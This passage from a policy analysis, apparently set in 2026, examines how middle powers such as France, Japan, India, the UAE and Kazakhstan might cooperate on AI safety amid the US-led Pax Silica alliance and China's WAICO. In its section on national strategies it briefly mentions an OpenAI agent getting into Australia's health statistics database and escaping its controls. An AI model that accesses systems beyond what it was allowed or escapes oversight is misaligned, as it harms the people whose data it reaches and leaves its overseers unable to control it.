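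| Missing at the start | The leading developers | Agreement between the two powers |

The proposals are less opposed than they look. The middle-power treaty is meant to force countries into a verification scheme, and it names MIRI's articles on verification as a suitable one. MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country as long as its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services. Such a group would need to include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

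The best use of chip supply chokepoints for safety may be to help verify an agreement between the United States and China to limit training. Someone would have to track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, which is practical only because so few companies make the chips and the equipment used to produce them. The Dutch company ASML and South Korea's SK Hynix could supply records of what they had sold and to whom. Washington would want this information, so the Dutch government could contribute without having to win a confrontation with the United States.

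It does require the superpowers to want an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when they might. It finds that a government can do better for itself by supporting a moratorium, depending on each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is. This contradicts critics of a moratorium, who say that each side will always do better by continuing, whatever the other does. The paper finds limited room for a moratorium at present but some signs of change.

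Pressure from middle powers could persuade a superpower to pause if it were already worried about a catastrophe, as a simple example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a superpower has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100 by racing, and values a pause at zero. Racing is then worth 50. If sanctions by middle powers would reduce that by 20, racing is still worth 30, so a superpower that sees no danger continues. If it also believed that racing carried a 10% chance of a catastrophe valued at minus 400, the value of racing would fall by another 40, to minus 10, and it would do better to pause. Without the sanctions, the same belief would leave racing worth 10, so it would continue.

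## What divides the middle powers from one another?

Middle powers could put pressure on a superpower only if enough of them acted together. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea hold important chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and by June 2026 all four had joined an American-led pact covering it. Alliances like this one divide middle powers most visibly. Their governments also want different things from AI and disagree about surveillance, weapons and how dangerous the most capable models are.

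### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the inputs to advanced AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names India, Norway, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the Philippines among the later signatories.

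The declaration is not binding, but members can join shared investments. The US government also wants them to cooperate on export controls and rely less on adversaries, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is milder. In it, the signatories only "express our desire" for an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that week that there was "no ceiling to technology", according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). A government that signed the statement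 could still want dangerous models tested, but it would find it more awkward to call for a limit on what models can do.

A smaller group went further on 15 November, when Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. The EU did not sign. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the declaration's five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The last group might deal with stolen models or cyberattacks, but none is specifically about testing frontier models or preventing loss of control.

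### France's objection

The EU had been slow to join Pax Silica. On 27 March 2026, the member states' representatives failed to give the European Commission permission to negotiate with Washington. France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. French diplomats denied that they were alone, saying that seven other governments also wanted more clarity and objected to the American refusal to negotiate (Agence Europe, *Pax Silica and semi-conductors*, 2026).

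France saw Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe and thought it contradicted the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. The Commission argued that coordinating with partners would create openings for European companies. Europe could not make enough advanced chips alone. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined individually, so a French veto would have split the EU without keeping all its members out.

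Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission eventually gave member states guarantees about how the initiative would work and what role they would have. Their representatives approved the plan without discussion on 3 June. The Commission signed on 25 June, while the American order of 12 June still barred Europeans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order clearly illustrated France's argument, but the EU joined anyway.

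### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica in June and in July signed the agreement founding WAICO, China's new organisation for AI access and standards. It has long sought good relations with rival powers. Washington wanted Kazakhstan as a member because of its uranium, according to *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026). Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year.

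The two memberships do not obviously conflict. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on sharing data, access to computing power or controlled technology. In January, before WAICO existed, Helberg seemed fairly relaxed about countries with close ties to China. He distinguished minerals from chipmaking and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity."

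The draft State Department letter that Reuters described in August was much stricter. It warned the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and said they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, but the wording was not limited to Chinese initiatives. The draft was undated, and officials might still change it.

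The effect on an independent safety coalition would depend largely on how Washington interpreted those words. Read literally, they cover only an initiative that both duplicates Pax Silica and conflicts with it. A group that shared test methods and warnings about incidents would probably do neither. A group that required testing before release might conflict with American policy, and one that withheld chipmaking machines to enforce a limit on training certainly would. But American officials would decide what counted as a conflict, so a cautious government might stay out of even a harmless group.

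Brookings warns against this kind of caution. It argues that if middle powers dropped every independent project that might look anti-American, they would have to accept priorities set in Washington. It recommends working inside Pax Silica where interests coincide and alongside it where they don't.

Several governments have already done this with safety texts, as the table shows.

| | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | September Call | Paris Call |
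|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| France | Through the EU | No | No | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

At least eight members of Pax Silica signed the September Call, about a month after the draft letter became public. Three of them, Australia, Singapore and the UAE, then signed the San Francisco Declaration, so supporting the Call had not excluded them from Washington's smaller group. However, the Call imposed no obligations. A coalition that fined American developers or restricted their supplies would test American tolerance much more.

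### Who hopes to gain from AI?

A country that hosts data centres or backs its own developer has more to lose from strict limits on AI than one that mainly suffers from cyberattacks and job losses. Most countries are in both positions to some degree.

France wants to be a centre of AI development. It is home to Mistral, and in June the Japanese group SoftBank announced plans to invest up to €75 billion in French data centres, according to Agence Europe. In November 2023, as the EU was finishing the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the models behind products such as ChatGPT should be governed by codes of conduct instead of stricter legal duties. Its leadership of the Paris Call is consistent with this position, because the Call asks developers for disclosure and only conditional support for outside testing.

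France's attitude to binding limits might depend on where governments set them. A limit at the level of today's best American models would stop Mistral's rivals first and give the French company time to catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed ban on training above 10^24 operations would probably stop Mistral too.

The UAE and Qatar have capital and energy but need American chips to turn these into an AI industry. The UAE has been unusually good at getting them. The Biden administration drew up a "diffusion framework" that sorted countries into three tiers and limited chip exports to the lower ones. President Trump scrapped it, and Leicht says the immediate reason was an export deal with the UAE that the framework would have prevented. He calls this the only semi-public example of serious AI diplomacy by a middle power.

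The UAE could hardly join sanctions against American developers, since its data centres depend on American export licences. Yet it signed the September Call, which includes a demand for mandatory testing. A business that rents out computing power would lose little from testing but could lose a great deal from a serious accident.

India has hardly any frontier development to protect, but it wants AI to help its economy grow. The declaration from its February summit favoured "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk describes as close to the Trump administration's position. India also has a partnership with the United States based on "pro-innovation regulation", according to the Atlantic Council. Washington is offering partner countries finance and a place for their leading companies in American AI systems. An Indian minister might reasonably see mandatory testing as a delay that rich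 countries can bear more easily. AI can also increasingly automate the work of India's large outsourcing industry, but testing models for dangerous abilities would not save those jobs.

Japan is interested in AI that works in the physical world. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in the Noetra project, and thinks Japan's best opportunity is in settings such as hospitals and power grids, where customers will pay more for reliability. That gives Japanese companies a commercial reason to want good safety standards. But Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and Japanese suppliers of chipmaking materials earn more when American companies build more data centres. Japan would probably support common tests more readily than a limit on growth.

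Countries such as Kenya and Sierra Leone have less to lose from limits on frontier models because they have no frontier developers and host few large AI data centres. Each has signed one of the autumn's texts, and Kenya is drafting some demanding rules of its own. These countries have strong reasons to want early warnings and technical help but little to bargain with.

People can also disagree with their own government about whether AI investment is worth having. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Such protests could make governments more cautious about data centres, but people who oppose a huge building project do not necessarily want stricter rules for frontier models.

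### Open models, surveillance and weapons

Governments that agree on testing may still disagree about openly downloadable models. Burnham wants powerful models to stay with "good actors". Mistral and a state-backed institute in the UAE have both published models openly. Brookings recommends open models as a fallback in case a country loses access to a proprietary one, and the June cut-off made that argument more persuasive.

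Open models may not always be available as a fallback. Many of the best are Chinese, and Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. A coalition could agree to test models before their developers publish the weights. Its members would still have to decide whether to block the release of a model that did badly, and those that relied on open models would have more reason to oppose blocking it.

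Middle powers differ on police surveillance. The EU's AI Act largely prevents police from using live facial recognition in public. Dubai's police have used it for years as part of a citywide camera network, and several Indian police forces also use facial recognition. Europeans disagree among themselves too. Before the 2024 Olympics, France passed a law that let AI analyse security footage for suspicious events, but not identify people by their faces.

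These differences matter for safety work because incident reports could contain information about the people using a model. If a developer reported a suspected cyberattack to every member of a coalition, some governments might learn the identity of a journalist or an opposition activist. Members could avoid much of this problem by sharing technical details of the attack without personal data.

Middle powers split along different lines over military AI. In December 2023, 152 countries, including France, Japan and the UK, voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. India was one of four that voted against it, and Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE abstained. The resolution only recognised the need to address the dangers and asked for a report, so a limit on such weapons would be much harder to agree on. A coalition could leave weapons out, as the AI Act does,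 but it then could not set rules for some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Do middle powers underestimate AI?

The governments also differ in how seriously they take loss of control. Finland and Norway launched an international appeal about it, and Burnham has a Cabinet committee on AI. India has put more emphasis on inclusion and access to computing power. Some of this is a difference in values, since a poorer country may care more about spreading the benefits of AI soon. Governments may also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

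Leicht argues that most middle powers badly underestimate how fast AI is advancing. His main evidence is their reaction to the diffusion framework. The framework put India in the second tier, which threatened its plans for large data centres, and divided EU members between tiers, which could have disrupted joint European projects. Leicht expected outrage or at least hard bargaining, but found little sign of either among senior politicians. He also says visits from the heads of AI companies have made some European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch.

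His essay predates the shocks of 2026. He warned that the United States might one day restrict foreign access to models as well as chips, which it did in June. He also doubted that any single event would wake middle powers up, which now looks too pessimistic, since the June cut-off and the July break-in got presidents and prime ministers involved. But his advice to judge countries by their actions still holds up fairly well. Middle powers have signed more statements about AI than they have passed laws on it, and they spend little compared with the American companies.

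Even if every government now took AI seriously, different expectations about when superintelligence will arrive could still divide them. A government that expects it within three years might accept a trade war to delay it, while one that expects it in thirty years would think that absurd, even if the two agreed on how bad a loss of control would be.

### Should a coalition admit only democracies?

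Carney's Davos speech mentioned cooperation on AI with "like-minded democracies", and there is a good case for a coalition limited to them. Members could share sensitive test results with less fear that another government would use them against its own citizens. Courts, opposition parties and journalists could also expose a government that misused the information or broke its promises.

Being a democracy is a poor guide to whether a government will support rules for frontier models. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the UAE signed the September Call, though none of them is a democracy. India, the world's largest democracy, did not sign. The United States is also a democracy, and its government is the strongest opponent of international oversight of AI.

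A democracies-only group would leave out China and some of the countries that host large data centres. Excluding China on principle would make the group less likely to win Beijing's trust, something Franklin hoped middle powers could do.

Carney has borrowed the phrase "values-based realism" from Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president who helped launch the September Call. Chicago Policy Review's *The Carney Doctrine* (2026) describes it as a foreign policy that still defends human rights but accepts that power and economic pressure shape what states can do. Applied to AI safety, this would mean choosing members according to the task. Almost any government could receive a warning that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a widely used model, but detailed results on how well a model can attack power grids should go only to governments that can keep them secret and have no obvious plans to use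 them.

By that standard, Kazakhstan's membership of WAICO alongside Russia and China would matter more than its elections. Some democracies might also fail to meet it if their testing institutes had poor security.

### National interest or global governance?

Leicht thinks safety advocates are asking middle powers for the wrong thing, and that they should help their own countries cope with the effects of AI instead of trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop it.

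He argues first that outside pressure does not work. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice effective, but expects developers to call on the US government for help once a rule becomes a real burden. He also doubts that the chapter adds much to California's transparency law. He is even less impressed by a UN campaign for "red lines" on AI, which he suspects most powerful decision-makers have never heard of.

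He also thinks the attempt does harm. If advocates ask a country to use its limited influence over Washington on a mission for all humanity, its government may stop listening to them on other subjects. He adds that some advocates have hesitated to support European frontier models for fear of adding another competitor to the race. A government worried about dependence can see this as putting a global cause ahead of the country's interests.

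He recommends work on misuse and economic disruption. Criminals and terrorists may attack rich middle powers early, because their governments are less prepared than the US government. AI could also replace workers in a country whose government cannot easily tax the American company that benefits. Advocacy groups have limited money and staff, so he would move most of these resources to these problems, though he thinks a few organisations should keep campaigning for global rules.

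The main objection to national strategies is that they leave shared risks unmanaged. Better defences might have kept an OpenAI agent out of Australia's database of health statistics, but they would not have stopped it escaping from its controls. Countries also tend to spend too little on work that benefits everyone. Suppose a testing programme cost €20 million a year and saved each of ten countries €5 million. Together they would gain a net €30 million, but any country that paid for it alone would lose €15 million, so none would start it if each looked only at its own budget.

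Leicht could reply that the programme is worthless if American companies ignore its findings. The EU's cases may soon provide some evidence. If the Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic and then backs down under American pressure, Leicht will have been right about the limits of European law. If the Commission gets the companies to contain their models better during testing, outside pressure will have achieved something he thought unrealistic.

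The choice is also less stark than he suggests. Australia has a clear national interest in hearing quickly about escaped agents, and the easiest way to get that information is to exchange it with others. Advocates could follow his advice on persuading governments and still ask for international cooperation. He leaves some room for this, since he thinks middle powers might regain influence over AI development if they first became stronger.

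### Rachman's doubts

Gideon Rachman is sceptical of the middle-power project as a whole. He wrote a column in The Straits Times after the November summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. Rachman called the summit "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which American, Soviet and British leaders discussed the future of Europe. He found it inconsequential, because the three leaders agreed on nothing significant, but also chilling. He worries that AI will make smaller nations more dependent on the great powers.

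Other critics question whether middle powers form a group at all. One article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says Carney's plan assumes they do. Another points to the close ties some Global South states keep with Russia, and to the EU's internal quarrels over a trade agreement with South America. Even close allies disagreed about Carney's diagnosis that the old order had broken down. Prospect's *Rupture?* (2026) describes his public disagreement with Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister.

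These are good reasons to doubt that middle powers will become a third force in world politics, but weaker reasons to doubt that they can cooperate on AI safety, which does not require a common policy on Russia or trade. Two countries can use the same test for biological weapons risk and still disagree about beef imports. Dependence is a more serious problem, because a government that relies on American chips and protection can drop out of any agreement when Washington objects. This may partly explain why support for the military AI summits fell so sharply in 2026.

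Bremmer (2026), founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also fears American and Chinese dominance but concludes that middle powers should act quickly. He expects the United States and China to sign separate deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security across the developing world, making their influence much harder for other countries to limit. If he is right, middle powers that wait until they are stronger, as Leicht's advice might imply, could end up with fewer partners.

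### Which kinds of cooperation can survive?

These divisions disrupt scientific cooperation least. Experts can take part in the *International AI Safety Report* without their governments choosing between Pax Silica and WAICO, and they can record a disagreement without resolving it. Both Chinese and American experts took part in the latest edition. Governments can easily ignore the report's findings, but they have little reason to block the work.

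Incident reporting comes second, at least for basic warnings. It may demand more political commitment than a joint test, but it depends less on shared values or a common ally. The UAE and Estonia both benefit from hearing about a flaw in a model they use, even if they disagree about facial recognition. Even the United States and China have agreed to alert each other. Reports that embarrass a country's own AI company, such as Mistral in France, will be the hardest to get. A deadline and a standard form would make delays easier to spot.

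Shared testing works well in a small group and gets harder as the group grows. Britain can work closely with Canada or Japan, but it could lose access to American models if it sent detailed cyber results to a member of WAICO. The group would also have to leave out tests of political content, because its members would never agree on them. Tests of open models are easier to share, because nobody needs a company's permission to run them.

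All these divisions make binding limits harder to agree on. The United States could put pressure on members one at a time, and a strict limit on training might threaten Mistral or the Gulf's data centres. Governments that doubt the danger would see little reason to accept these risks. A narrow rule, such as a ban on letting AI help people make biological weapons, would have better prospects. No country's growth plans depend on allowing that, so India and the UAE could accept the ban almost as easily as Norway.
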